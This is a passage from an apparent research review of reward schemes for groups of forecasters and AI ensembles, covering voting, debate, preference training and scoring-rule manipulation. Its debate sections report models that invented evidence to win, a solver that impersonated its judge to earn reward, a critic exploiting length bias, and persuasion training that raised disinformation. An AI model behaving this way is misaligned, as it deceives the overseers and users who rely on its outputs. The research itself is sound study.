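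constant + kβᵢ − ρᵢ

where k measures how much a factor's weight helps a member vote correctly. Members move between factors until all the watched ones pay the same, so ρᵢ = kβᵢ − λ for some constant λ. If kβᵢ is below λ, nobody watches the factor, because even alone on it a member would earn less than on a crowded but more important one. With 10,000 factors, k is about 0.014, and the shares add up to 1 only if members ignore every factor with a weight below about 0.88. They therefore watch about 12% of the factors, close to the simulated result. With 100 factors they would watch about 38%, so the neglect grows with the complexity of the question.

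An even spread of members across factors falls short because the plain vote gives trivial factors as much influence as important ones. An aggregator that knew the factors' weights could correct this completely. It could not fully correct the split prize, under which members watch only 10% of the factors. Even a perfect weighting of those would make the joint answer right only about 67% of the time.

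Mann and Helbing think the split prize closely imitates prediction markets, and they conclude that markets may neglect many weak sources of information. That conclusion does not directly apply to a market scoring rule, which pays nothing for information already in the shared forecast.

### Paying only correct minorities

The four-factor example shows how the minority reward corrects the group. With 72% of members watching the first factor, the vote is wrong whenever the other three factors outweigh it. On those questions, the members watching the other three are right and in the minority, so they earn the reward. Members watching the first factor never earn it, because they are always in the majority. Members therefore switch away from the first factor until fewer than half watch it. If too many switch, the vote starts to fail on questions where the first factor and one other outweigh the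 remaining two, and members watching the first factor earn the reward again.

With many factors, the same process leads members to spread out across the factors in proportion to their weights. The vote then reproduces the formula that determines the outcome, so it is always right. Nobody can be right in a minority, so all rewards fall to zero and no member has a reason to switch factors. Mann and Helbing prove that the group returns to this state after some kinds of small disturbance. Their simulations reached it both from an even spread and from a start with half the members on the most important factor.

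However, a reward that disappears when the group succeeds would be hard to use, because if watching a factor costs anything, members of a successful group lose money and have a reason to stop watching. The simulations avoid this problem because watching is free and the program rescales rewards so that the average stays at 1.

The minority reward can also encourage members to vote dishonestly. The model excludes this possibility because it assumes that each member votes as its factor indicates. Suppose members know only that yes is correct on 90% of questions. While most vote yes, a member can earn the minority reward only by voting no, and only on the 10% of questions where no is correct. Members therefore gain by switching to no until the vote is close to even, and the majority no longer reflects what they all know.

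### Paying members who correct the group

Wang, Su and Plotkin (2026), in *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines*, describe a related reward that they and Long Wang proposed in the journal *PNAS* in 2025. It favors "reformers", members whose opinions push the group's prediction toward the truth. If a member's opinion is a, the truth is y and the group's prediction is ŷ, the member receives

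a(y − ŷ)

Suppose the truth is +1 and the group votes −1. A member with an opinion of +0.5 earns 1, and a member with −0.5 loses 1. When the group is right, everyone receives zero.

If every opinion is either +1 or −1, this reward equals four times the minority reward minus an amount that is the same for all members. Members who copy higher earners respond only to differences in reward, so the two schemes give them the same incentives. The newer scheme also works for opinions of different strengths.

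The reward is also roughly proportional to the member's marginal contribution, which is how much the group's squared error would rise without that member. Suppose the group's prediction ŷ is the sum of its members' opinions and its error is E = y − ŷ. Without a member whose opinion is a, the error would be E + a, so the squared error would be higher by 2aE + a². When a is small compared with E, this is about 2aE, or twice the member's reward.

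The reward also leads the group toward the best linear prediction. A member that watches factor x and reports cx has an expected reward of c times the average value of x(y − ŷ). Unless this average is zero, the member can raise its expected reward by changing c. When the average is zero for every factor, the group's errors are uncorrelated with all of them, which is the condition that defines a least-squares regression. In the simulations of Wang and colleagues, groups voting on linear problems with 10, 50 or 100 factors became almost perfectly accurate. Rewarding members for their own accuracy instead led them all to watch the most predictive factor.

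### Problems that one vote can't solve

These results hold only when the factors' effects add up. Suppose the answer is yes if exactly one of two factors is positive. Knowing one factor doesn't help predict the answer, and neither does adding up opinions about each one. Wang and colleagues prove that a single vote can't solve such problems under any reward if each member watches one factor. In their simulations, the group did no better than chance. Hong and colleagues had also found that split prizes helped less when factors interacted.

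Changing the aggregator to two layers of voting lets three groups of three solve the problem. In the first group, one member votes yes if the first factor is positive, another votes yes if the second factor is negative, and the third always votes no. The second group does the same with the factors swapped, and everyone in the third group always votes yes.

| First factor | Second factor | First group | Second group | Third group | Majority of groups |
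|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Positive | Negative | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Negative | Positive | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negative | Negative | No | No | Yes | No |

Members do not find such arrangements under the reformer reward, because they are rewarded or penalized for the joint error even when their own group had no effect on it. Wang and colleagues therefore give a member the reward a(y − ŷ) only when its opinion is large enough to tip its own group's vote. With about 10,000 members in 101 groups, this "marginal feedback" produced accuracies of 92% to 97% on four problems with two factors.

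Harder problems needed more layers. Members were rewarded only if they could tip the vote at every layer between them and the final answer. On a problem of the same type with six factors, the best accuracy was 57% with two layers, 87% with three and 90% with four. But each added layer makes rewards rarer, so the group learns more slowly. Rewarding members for their marginal contributions to a vote has the same drawback.

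### What the simulations assume

The basic model treats the factors as independent, which is rarely true of real sources. Mann and Helbing show that minority rewards still work with correlated factors as long as the number of effectively independent factors keeps growing with the total number of factors. If all the factors move together, each gives the same information, so no reward can create diversity.

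The results also depend partly on how members learn. In Hong and colleagues' simulations with five equal factors, copying lowered the group's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points under a fixed reward and 0.9 under a split prize. The type of reward had a larger effect, as replacing the fixed reward with a split prize added 9 to 11 points. Copying can be useful in other tasks. *Payoff selectivity drives collective intelligence during dynamic resource tracking in humans* reports that groups tracking a moving resource did well when people attended selectively to successful members. But that task rewards finding a good location, and a group can benefit when everyone goes to the same one, whereas an average or a vote gains little from members who all use the same evidence.

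Like individual scores, all these rewards require the correct answer, and Mann and Helbing explicitly exclude questions whose answer never becomes known.

### Copying earlier answers

Rewards can also affect whether members report their own evidence or repeat what others have said, and experiments with people can test this. In *Information Cascades* (Hung and Plott, 2001), participants took turns announcing which of two states they thought a random draw had selected. Each had a private signal and knew all the earlier announcements. An information cascade starts when people follow the earlier announcements regardless of their own signals.

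Suppose nine people each have an independent signal that is right two times in three, and the two states are equally likely. The table compares announcing one's own signal with announcing whichever state seems more likely given the signal and all earlier announcements. (When the two seem equally likely, people follow their own signal.)

| What people announce | Average person is right | Majority is right |
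|---|---|---|
| Their own signal | 66.7% | 85.5% |
| The more likely state | 74.8% | 79.5% |

People who want to be right themselves should therefore follow the earlier announcements, though this makes the majority less accurate. When all nine people report their signals honestly, the majority vote makes the best use of the evidence, so under a shared reward nobody can gain by being the only one to report differently.

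Hung and Plott paid participants in three ways. When they paid each person for a correct announcement, cascades formed, as in earlier experiments. When they paid everyone according to whether the majority was right, cascades became much less common. When they paid people more for matching the majority than for being right, substantial cascades formed again. The experiment supports the prediction that individual pay encourages herding, in a setting where the best strategy for an individual clearly conflicts with the best strategy for the group.

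### Seeing the group's average

In the experiment by Bazazi and colleagues, 141 participants in 23 groups answered 16 questions about locations in London, such as where most of the city's Korean residents live, by moving a dot on a map. Everyone answered each question twice. Before the second answer, participants saw the map again, and on half of the questions they also saw a star at the average position of their group's first answers.

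Under individual pay, participants entered a prize draw if their own second answer fell in the correct square of a grid. Under group pay, they entered the draw if the group's answer was accurate. The researchers measured group error as the distance from the average second answer to the correct location, and diversity as the distance from each second answer to the average first answer. The table shows the estimated probability that the star had an effect in the stated direction. A value of 50% would mean the data favored neither direction.

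| Effect of showing the star | Individual pay | Group pay |
|---|---|---|
| Less diversity | 99.88% | 73.35% |
| More group error | 99.57% | 69.13% |

There is therefore strong evidence that the star did harm under individual pay, but only weak evidence that it did under group pay. This doesn't show that the harm was larger under individual pay, because one estimate can be much more certain than another without being much larger. Averaged over questions with and without the star, the probability that the pay schemes differed in group error was only 65.35%. But that comparison is a poor test of the theory, because individual pay should encourage copying only when there is something to copy.

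An average is usually more accurate than a single answer, so it makes sense for an individual to move toward it. Bazazi and colleagues argue that people who expected a reward for their own accuracy did this, which made their answers less diverse and therefore made the group less accurate.

The last step doesn't follow from the arithmetic. Suppose that three members estimate 90, 100 and 116, and each then moves halfway to their average of 102. They now report 96, 101 and 109, which still average 102. Diversity and the average individual error have fallen by the same amount. The group's error can change only if some members move further than others or do something besides move toward the average. Perhaps the better-informed participants gave way more than the others, or people followed the star instead of using their second look at the map to improve their answers. The measure of diversity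 can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Why experiments on pay and copying disagree

Other experiments have found that individual rewards reduce copying. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Solomon Asch's experiment, in which actors give the same wrong answer about the length of a line before the real participant answers. The 210 participants gave wrong answers 33% of the time without a reward for correct answers and 25% of the time with one. Franzen and Mader also review five earlier studies, including the one by Bazazi and colleagues.

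| Experiment | Task | Effect of individual rewards on copying |
|---|---|---|
| Franzen and Mader | Comparing lines | Less |
| Baron and colleagues, easy version | Eyewitness identification | Less |
| Baron and colleagues, hard version | Eyewitness identification | More |
| Bhanot and Williamson | Trivia, with the most popular answer shown | More |
| Andersson and colleagues | Predicting stock prices | Less |
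| Fujita and Mori | Comparing lines | Less (none remained) |
| Bazazi and colleagues | Locating places on a map | More |

Perhaps a reward for accuracy makes people do whatever they think will make their own answer more accurate. On an easy question they can trust their own eyes and ignore the group, but on a hard one other people's answers may be the best evidence they have. This would explain why Baron and colleagues got opposite results when they gave 90 participants easy and hard versions of the same tasks. In the easy version, a chance to win $20 cut conformity by about half, to 15%, although the experiment was small. The explanation also fits the line, trivia and map experiments. It fits less well with Andersson and colleagues' result, because stock prices are hard to predict, but their participants may have doubted that the other forecasts were any better than their own.

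The experiments also make different comparisons. Franzen and Mader, Baron and colleagues, and Bhanot and Williamson compared paying individuals for accuracy with not paying them for it, so their results don't show how people would respond to group pay. Fujita and Mori compared individual with group rewards and found the opposite of Bazazi and colleagues. But only ten people in the minority received individual rewards, and some participants may have noticed the trick used to show different lines to people in the same room.

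Less copying does not always make a group more accurate. Yang and Grenier's *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices* describes the experimental findings as mixed, with social influence helping some groups and harming others. In Asch's design, resisting the actors always helps because they are always wrong. In a real ensemble, other members' answers usually contain some information, so their effect on accuracy depends on whether a member combines them with its own evidence or drops that evidence.

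An organizer can prevent the kind of copying seen in these experiments by hiding members' answers until everyone has reported, as Metaculus did with its professional forecasters. But hiding answers would not fix the problem in the simulations, where the reward affected which factors members watched even when they learned alone.

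## Do individual rewards make AI ensembles and debaters less accurate?

Language models allow a more direct test of the theory than simulated voters do. If the theory holds, rewarding a model for the accuracy of each answer should make its individual answers more accurate but also more alike, so voting over them improves accuracy less.

### Training on single answers, then voting

In *Adapter Thickets*, Williams, Tureci and Narasimhan (2026) ran this test on four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model made eight attempts at each of 2,000 math problems, and an attempt earned a reward of 1 if its final answer was right and 0 otherwise. Training changed only an *adapter*, a small set of added weights. The researchers then sampled 160 answers to each problem in five math and logic benchmarks and took the most common one as the joint answer.

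They also split the same problems and the same number of attempts among 2, 4, 8 or 16 adapters, training each on its own random share. These ensembles also cast 160 votes, so with 16 adapters, each cast ten. For comparison, they also stopped the single adapter's training at about the point where one of the split adapters would have finished. The table shows averages over three training runs.

| Model | Gain in single-answer accuracy from full training | Vote, untrained | Vote, one adapter, fully trained | Vote, one adapter, stopped early | Vote, 16 adapters |
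|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +7.3 points | 51.3% | 51.6% | 52.2% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +1.0 | 63.8% | 59.0% | 63.5% | 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.7 | 69.5% | 67.8% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +9.7 | 55.6% | 51.5% | 55.8% | 57.0% |

Full training made single answers more accurate on every model, but on three of the four it made the vote less accurate than the untrained model's. The size of the loss is uncertain, since the 4.8-point drop for Qwen2.5-3B is smaller than the standard deviation of its three runs, 5.1 points. Splitting helped more consistently. The split adapters beat the fully trained one by 0.8 to 6.3 points, for every model and every number of adapters.

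A vote can get worse while single answers get better because a large vote returns the model's most likely answer, even if the model gives that answer less than half the time. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 40% of the time and its mistakes are spread over many different answers. A large vote is then right on both. If training raises the model's accuracy to 95% on the first problem but lowers it to 5% on the second, where it gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time, its average accuracy rises to 50%, but the vote is right only on the first problem.

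The measurements fit this pattern. As Llama's training went on, its single-answer accuracy rose from 30.0% to 38.9%, while the error correlation between its samples rose from 0.28 to 0.46. By the effective-number formula, this means that its samples, however many are drawn, can be worth at most 2.2 independent answers, down from 3.6. The vote's accuracy reached 58.5% a quarter of the way through training and then fell to 51.5%. For the two larger Qwen models, no checkpoint's vote was more accurate than the untrained model's. Williams and colleagues explain that training concentrates a model's output on behavior that already earns rewards, so its samples increasingly make the same mistakes.

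Given 160 attempts at each problem, the fully trained adapter found at least one correct solution to fewer problems than the untrained model did in seven of eight tests, which included programming. A better aggregator therefore could not have recovered everything that was lost.

The harm is smaller with fewer votes, however. With 16 votes, the fully trained adapter was as accurate as the untrained model on average, and with 160 it was 2.6 points less accurate. On Llama, it went from 1.8 points ahead to 4.1 behind. An ensemble of five or ten answers would probably lose little accuracy, and might gain some because each answer is more accurate.

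Most of the benefit of splitting came from training each adapter for less time. With 160 votes, the split adapters beat the fully trained one by an average of 3.3 points across all settings, but beat the adapter stopped early by only 0.3. Splitting preserved more individual accuracy than stopping early did. On the two models that gained most from training, members of the 16-adapter ensembles kept 63% to 70% of the gain, compared with 8% to 30% for the adapter stopped early. Giving each adapter its own subject, such as algebra or geometry, worked no better than dividing the problems at random, and the members' errors were just as correlated.

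The experiment gave every adapter the same individual reward, so the harm came from concentrating the training in one model, not from individual scoring alone. The experiment did not include a reward for the vote's accuracy or the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. That penalty might have preserved more variety.

### What preference training adds to shared errors

Most chat models have already been trained with another kind of individual reward before they join an ensemble. This preference training raises the probability of answers that raters preferred to the alternatives. Begin and colleagues measured how it affects error correlation. They used questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and gave each question one right and one wrong option.

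A market of ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B chose the right option on 67.6% of questions, compared with 70.2% for one copy alone. The confidence intervals overlap, so the market may not have been worse, but pooling ten copies did not visibly improve accuracy. Markets of 5 to 40 copies scored between 66.0% and 69.6%, with no upward trend as the market grew.

The next table compares models before and after preference training. The earlier versions had only learned to imitate sample answers.

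| Model | Error correlation before | Error correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton's version of Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The third row probably exaggerates the effect, because the earlier version was barely better than guessing, and random guesses are uncorrelated. The Tulu models give a more reliable estimate, an increase of 0.24 to 0.28.

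Preference training can't explain all the correlation. Copies of Llama 3.1 8B with only pretraining had a correlation of 0.36, and models from four different families averaged 0.40. Some of this correlation arises because models learn from similar texts, and some because all models tend to miss hard questions. So a correlation of roughly 0.4 seems to exist without preference training, though these figures come from different models and can't be subtracted exactly.

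Greater ability could also have raised the correlation. Kim cites two studies that found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. But the smaller Tulu model became only 2.3 points more accurate while its correlation rose by 0.24, so ability probably accounts for little of that increase.

Begin and colleagues compared the correlations before and after preference training but not the accuracy of markets, so their results don't show whether preference training makes a group less accurate. At 70 billion parameters, a group of copies from before preference training would have to gain ten points from pooling just to match a single copy with it.

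Reducing the correlation also did not clearly improve accuracy. Giving ten copies different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44, and market accuracy rose from 70.4% to 73.2%, well within the margin of error. Varying the randomness of the copies' answers lowered the correlation about as much, but accuracy fell to 66.0%. Mixing Llama with Qwen2.5 raised the effective number of members from 1.4 to about 2.3. In Kim's tests of 30 models, among groups of similar ability, those with more shared errors did gain less from voting, but the association was modest. Begin and colleagues mostly used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a benchmark of common misconceptions may overstate how often models err together on other questions.

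### Rewarding debaters for winning

In a competitive debate, two members defend opposite answers, and the one whose answer the judge picks earns the reward. A member that defends answer a therefore has an expected reward of

P(the judge picks a)

When a debater is rewarded for convincing the judge, the correct answer affects the reward only through the judge's decision. If a sound argument convinces the judge 60% of the time and an invented quotation does so 70% of the time, the debater gets a higher average reward by inventing the quotation, whichever side is right.

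Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, model such a debate as "cheap talk", a game in which sending a message does not directly affect anyone's payoff. In one equilibrium of this game, the messages carry no information, so the joint answer is no better than the judge's own. They also prove that collaborative debate does at least as well as competitive debate, but the theorem compares the best equilibrium for collaboration with the worst one for competition. It also assumes that collaborating debaters receive a reward exactly equal to the amount of information they provide about the correct answer. The theory therefore shows that a reward for winning does not guarantee an improvement, but it does not show that collaboration would do better in practice.

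In their experiments, pairs of models looked for errors in GPT-4's responses. The next table shows F2 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and give more weight to finding real errors than to avoiding false alarms. The first model in each pair also served as the judge, and each score is an average of ten runs.

| Pair | Better model alone | Debate to win | Debate to reach consensus | Collaborative debate |
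|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Models that debated to win did far worse than the better model alone. They invented evidence and overstated their confidence. Debaters told to reach consensus often dropped useful disagreements, and a strong model sometimes gave up a correct judgment to agree with a weak one. In single runs on six pairs, collaborative debate beat a plain vote by about 3 to 13 points.

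Chen and colleagues stated the goals in prompts and did not train the models on them. Their collaborative and competitive debates also differed in more than the incentive. Collaborative debaters had to supply exact quotations, which a program checked, and look for flaws in their own claims. They debated only when their first answers differed. Adding that last rule to competitive debate helped, but it still did worse than collaborative debate for every pair.

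Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, compared two objectives and kept everything else the same. Two debaters read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it, before a judge that hadn't read the story. The researchers started with 35 strategy prompts. In each generation, they kept the better half and had a model write variations on them. One version ranked prompts by how often they won, and the other ranked pairs of prompts by how often the judge reached the correct answer.

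After 20 generations, selecting for wins often produced judgments on new questions that were at least as accurate as those from selecting for correctness. It also produced a smaller gap between accuracy on the selection questions and on new ones in 83% of the conditions. But the advantage was clearest with few questions, and some conditions used only three for selection and three for the test. With 100 questions, selecting for correctness did slightly better on the 32-billion-parameter model. In one run, prompts that told the debater to deceive overtook prompts based on rational argument in the last two generations. Reedi and colleagues advise against using persuasion as the only objective.

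The two experiments may disagree because their judges had access to different information. A judge that hasn't read the story depends on the debaters for evidence, so even a one-sided argument can help it. Chen and colleagues' judge could examine the response itself, and misleading arguments could overturn a judgment it would have got right alone. Honest debaters may also have a natural advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models argued most persuasively for positions they held, though this helps the group only when those beliefs are correct.

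### Debaters trained to win

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes training debaters' weights with a reward for winning. One model both solved math problems and criticized the solutions. A weaker judge, kept fixed during training, voted eight times on whether each answer was correct. If six votes favored the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25.

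Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as before. The solver's peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. With a critic, its accuracy also stayed near the peak, which matters when a developer has no correct answers to help decide when to stop training.

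So a reward for winning can help when two debaters have opposing interests. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favored long responses. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Even when prompted to confirm correct solutions, the critic learned during training to attack them, often over trivial ambiguities in the problem.

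Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, which is closer to rewarding the joint answer. That critic improved only slowly, although the model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade. The test used fixed solutions, so it doesn't show which reward would have produced the better solver.

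*MAPoRL* (2025) describes a mixed reward that gives debaters extra credit for persuading others of correct answers and for accepting correct answers from others. This reward could discourage empty persuasion, but the developer needs to know the correct answers to calculate it.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate on programming and logic problems helped only when the critic was better at recognizing correct answers than the judge was alone. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening position, and rebuttals made no difference. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that when the prompt made winning the primary objective and forbade conceding, human judges corrected their mistakes but weaker AI models did not.

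### Training for an audience's approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what happens when the judge rewards appeal instead of truth. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. They had twenty simulated people choose between two competing messages, and trained the models on the winning messages.

In the election task, Llama's vote share against its untrained version was 4.9 percentage points above an even split after training. The share of its messages containing disinformation rose from 5.08% to 6.41%, an increase of 26.2%. The paper's summary instead pairs Llama's vote gain with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, which comes from the other model, Qwen, under a different training method. Harmful content became more common in nine of ten comparisons across the three tasks. The exception was Llama's disinformation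 on social media, which fell.

These results apply to an ensemble whose developer selects or trains members on what users like. They apply less directly to an ensemble with a judge that is trying to find the truth, because El and Zou's audience chose the message it preferred, and neither writer could challenge the other's claims. But asking a judge about correctness doesn't remove the incentive to mislead. Kenton and colleagues' judge assessed correctness, and the solver still learned to fool it.

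### Debate or a vote

Many systems use debate without a judge, in which members read one another's answers, revise their own, and then vote. *Debate or Vote* (2025) argues that most of the benefit comes from the vote. In its model, members' average accuracy follows a martingale, meaning that its expected value stays the same from one round to the next.

Debate can erase the gain from voting when members copy each other. Suppose three members each have an independent 60% chance of being right on a question with two options. An immediate majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. If each member instead copies a randomly chosen member in every round, the expected share of right answers stays at 60%, so when the members eventually all agree, their shared answer is right only 60% of the time.

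*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this result with a theorem by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat a vote. That theorem assumes that members do better in the next round if someone has given a clearly correct answer, so the two theories differ mainly over whether members can recognize a right answer. *When Debate Helps* (2026) similarly concludes that debate helps when a minority gives a correct answer and the final step can verify it. Correct minority answers are common on hard math problems, where Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Control and Injection for Multi-Agent Aggregation*, found that at least one sampled answer was right 83.6% of the time, but a majority vote chose a right answer only 72.2% of the time.

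In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this gap debate closes. Three copies of a model answered each question and then debated for three rounds. In a control condition, each copy reconsidered its answer for three rounds without seeing the others'. Debate was 1.2 points more accurate than a vote on the first answers for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.5 points more accurate, which may be chance. But all three copies agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 points more often after debate than in the control condition.

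Debate mostly spread the answer that a vote would have chosen anyway. When two of the three members agreed at first and the debate ended in a unanimous answer, that answer was the original majority's in 73% to 83% of cases. On questions where the members disagreed at first, three members were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent ones after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after as many rounds of separate reflection. A unanimous answer after a long debate is therefore little better evidence than one member's answer.

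Debate can also lead correct members to abandon their answers. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports that members who started in a correct majority stayed right more than 97% of the time, but that a wrong majority made members less likely to correct themselves. When Lee and colleagues showed a model one argument for the answer it had chosen and two for a rival answer, it abandoned its wrong choices more often (59.8%) than its right ones (19.1%). Some of these changes would have happened anyway, since models also changed their answers when the researchers simply repeated the question.

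*SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of other models' answers. When members of a debate disagreed at first, wrong arguments swayed the correct member 35% to 40% of the time. Debate among copies of Qwen3-4B lowered accuracy from 87.81% to 87.04%. The best debate among different models reached 84.52%, 3.29 points below its strongest member.

Promising members an individual reward doesn't seem to stop them from abandoning right answers. In the debates in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), the prompt promised each member 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The promise did not significantly reduce switches from right answers to wrong ones, and in many cases it increased them. Some of the experiments with people also found more copying under individual rewards. But the debaters' reward existed only in the prompt, and the models may have responded to it as little as Moon's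 models responded to the stated value of abstaining.

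## Can members manipulate scores, markets and wagers?

A proper score makes honesty the best choice for a member that acts alone, but members that coordinate their reports can do better than by reporting honestly. Suppose one member believes an event has a probability of 0.4 and another believes 0.8. The table shows their Brier scores if they report honestly and if they agree to report 0.6.

| Outcome and reports | First member's loss | Second member's loss | Total |
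|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens, honest reports | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Event happens, both report 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Event doesn't happen, honest reports | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Event doesn't happen, both report 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

The total falls by 0.08 either way, twice the variance of the two honest forecasts. One member always does worse, so the two need a way to share the gain. If the event happens, the first member can give the second 0.16 of the 0.20 it saved, leaving each 0.04 better off. Copies of one model that train a single set of weights wouldn't need these transfers, because the training update adds up their rewards. They would still have to learn one another's forecasts before reporting.

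The agreement leaves the plain average at 0.6, but it hides the members' disagreement, so the aggregator can't give more weight to the more reliable member or record which one was closer. The members can also shift the average, because any shared report from 0.553 to 0.632 lowers their total loss under both outcomes.

Chun and Shachter proved in 2011 that every strictly proper scoring rule gives members this opportunity whenever they disagree. The weighted-score wagering mechanism has the same weakness, and can also offer a single member a riskless profit. If a third member joins and all three stake 1, the pair gains 0.027 at the third member's expense by reporting 0.6. Under a market scoring rule, by contrast, the payments to coalition members who move one after another add up to the change in score from the first forecast to the last, so they do best by moving the forecast to what they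 jointly believe.

### A payment rule that resists coalitions

With only two members, the developer can pay each one its own score minus the other's. The payments always add up to zero, so the pair has nothing to gain. In larger groups, however, a coalition could still profit at the expense of members outside it. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free*, found a rule that prevents this for any number of members, m. Member i receives

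Sᵢ − (m − 1)²S₋ᵢ

where Sᵢ is its own quadratic score and S₋ᵢ is the score of the other members' average forecast. (An extra term deals with forecasts of exactly 0 or 1.)

Let aᵢ be member i's forecast minus the outcome, and let A be the sum of these gaps over all members. If the score is one minus the Brier score, the payment is a constant plus (A − aᵢ)² − aᵢ², which simplifies to A² − 2Aaᵢ. A coalition's total payment therefore depends on the sum of its members' reports, not on how they divide it, so replacing reports of 0.4 and 0.8 with two reports of 0.6 gains nothing. Changing the sum raises the coalition's payment under one outcome but lowers it under the other.

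Under this rule, a member loses money when the others are accurate together, and in a group of ten the rule multiplies their score by 81. This doesn't change what a member acting alone should report, but it would make the reward a very noisy training signal. If members exchange messages, the rule also gives each of them a reason to mislead the rest. An earlier partial solution by Freeman and colleagues works only if forecasts stay at least some distance ε from 0 and 1, and its payments can grow exponentially with 1/ε.

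The rule also prevents only guaranteed gains, so a coalition can still raise its expected payment by misreporting. Suppose three members all believe the probability is 0.5. If they all report 0.5, each receives −2.25 under either outcome. If they all report 1, each receives −3 or 0, for an expected payment of −1.5. Neyman and Roughgarden left open whether any strictly proper rule can also prevent coalitions from raising their expected payment.

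### Reporting at once, waiting and bluffing

Under a market scoring rule, a single member can gain by misleading the others if it has more than one turn. Suppose two members take turns in the order A, B, A. The table shows A's expected earnings under the logarithmic rule, in units of b, if it reports honestly on its first turn and if it leaves the forecast unchanged until B has reported.

| What the two members know | A reports at once | A waits for B |
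|---|---|---|
| Each has evidence that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors | 0.193 | 0.126 |
| Each sees one of two fair coins, and the event happens if both land heads | 0.216 | 0.347 |

In both cases the final forecast reflects everything A and B know, so their expected total reward is fixed, and A does best by leaving B as little of it as possible. In the first case, A's report partly reveals B's likely evidence, so B has less to add. In the second, the two coins are independent, but if A's coin landed heads, the answer depends entirely on B's, so an honest report from A makes B's information more valuable.

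Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, proved that this difference holds generally for the logarithmic rule. In their first case, evidence is independent given the outcome, and reporting honestly at once is the only equilibrium, whether or not the number of turns is limited. For example, customers may each observe whether a product breaks in its first month, which happens 1% of the time with good materials and 10% with poor ones.

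In the second case, the members' evidence is unconditionally independent and helps determine the outcome, as votes determine an election. Reporting honestly right away is then not an equilibrium, and if members have unlimited turns, no equilibrium reveals all their evidence in a finite number of trades. A member may wait, or it may bluff by moving the forecast against its own evidence and later profit from the others' mistakes. A member that bluffs has to do so unpredictably, because the others could reverse a report that was always false.

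Gao, Zhang and Chen, in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act*, worked out the equilibria of the second case with a limited number of turns. A member whose last turn comes after another's reveals nothing until the other has finished, so members compete to report last. Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, extended both results to other kinds of evidence. Members rush to report if the pieces of evidence are substitutes, meaning that each is worth less once the others are known, as with a barometer reading and a look at the clouds. They delay if each piece is worth more once the others are known, as with temperature and dew point, which predict rain much better together than separately. The developer can't always prevent delay by changing the scoring rule, because for some kinds of evidence no rule makes the pieces substitutes.

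A developer can instead give each member only one turn, since a member that cares only about its payments reports honestly on its last turn. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues analyze another option, which is to shrink the payments for later moves. In the coin example, waiting is no better than reporting at once if the third move earns less than 62% of what the first would. They prove that with such discounting and unlimited turns, the forecast converges to the fully informed one in every equilibrium, even when the members' evidence is unconditionally independent.

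People follow these predictions only under some conditions. In a laboratory experiment by Jian and Sami, participants behaved as predicted when everyone knew the order of trading in advance. Language models seem to hold back information without planning when to release it. In 99% of Galanis's markets, the traders' public comments were on average shorter than their private notes. The traders became more truthful in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in markets that lasted nine rounds. They did not become more truthful on their own last turns, when they had nothing to lose by being honest. The third trader always moved in rounds 3, 6 and 9, so the pattern may partly reflect that trader's position.

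### Stakes outside the market

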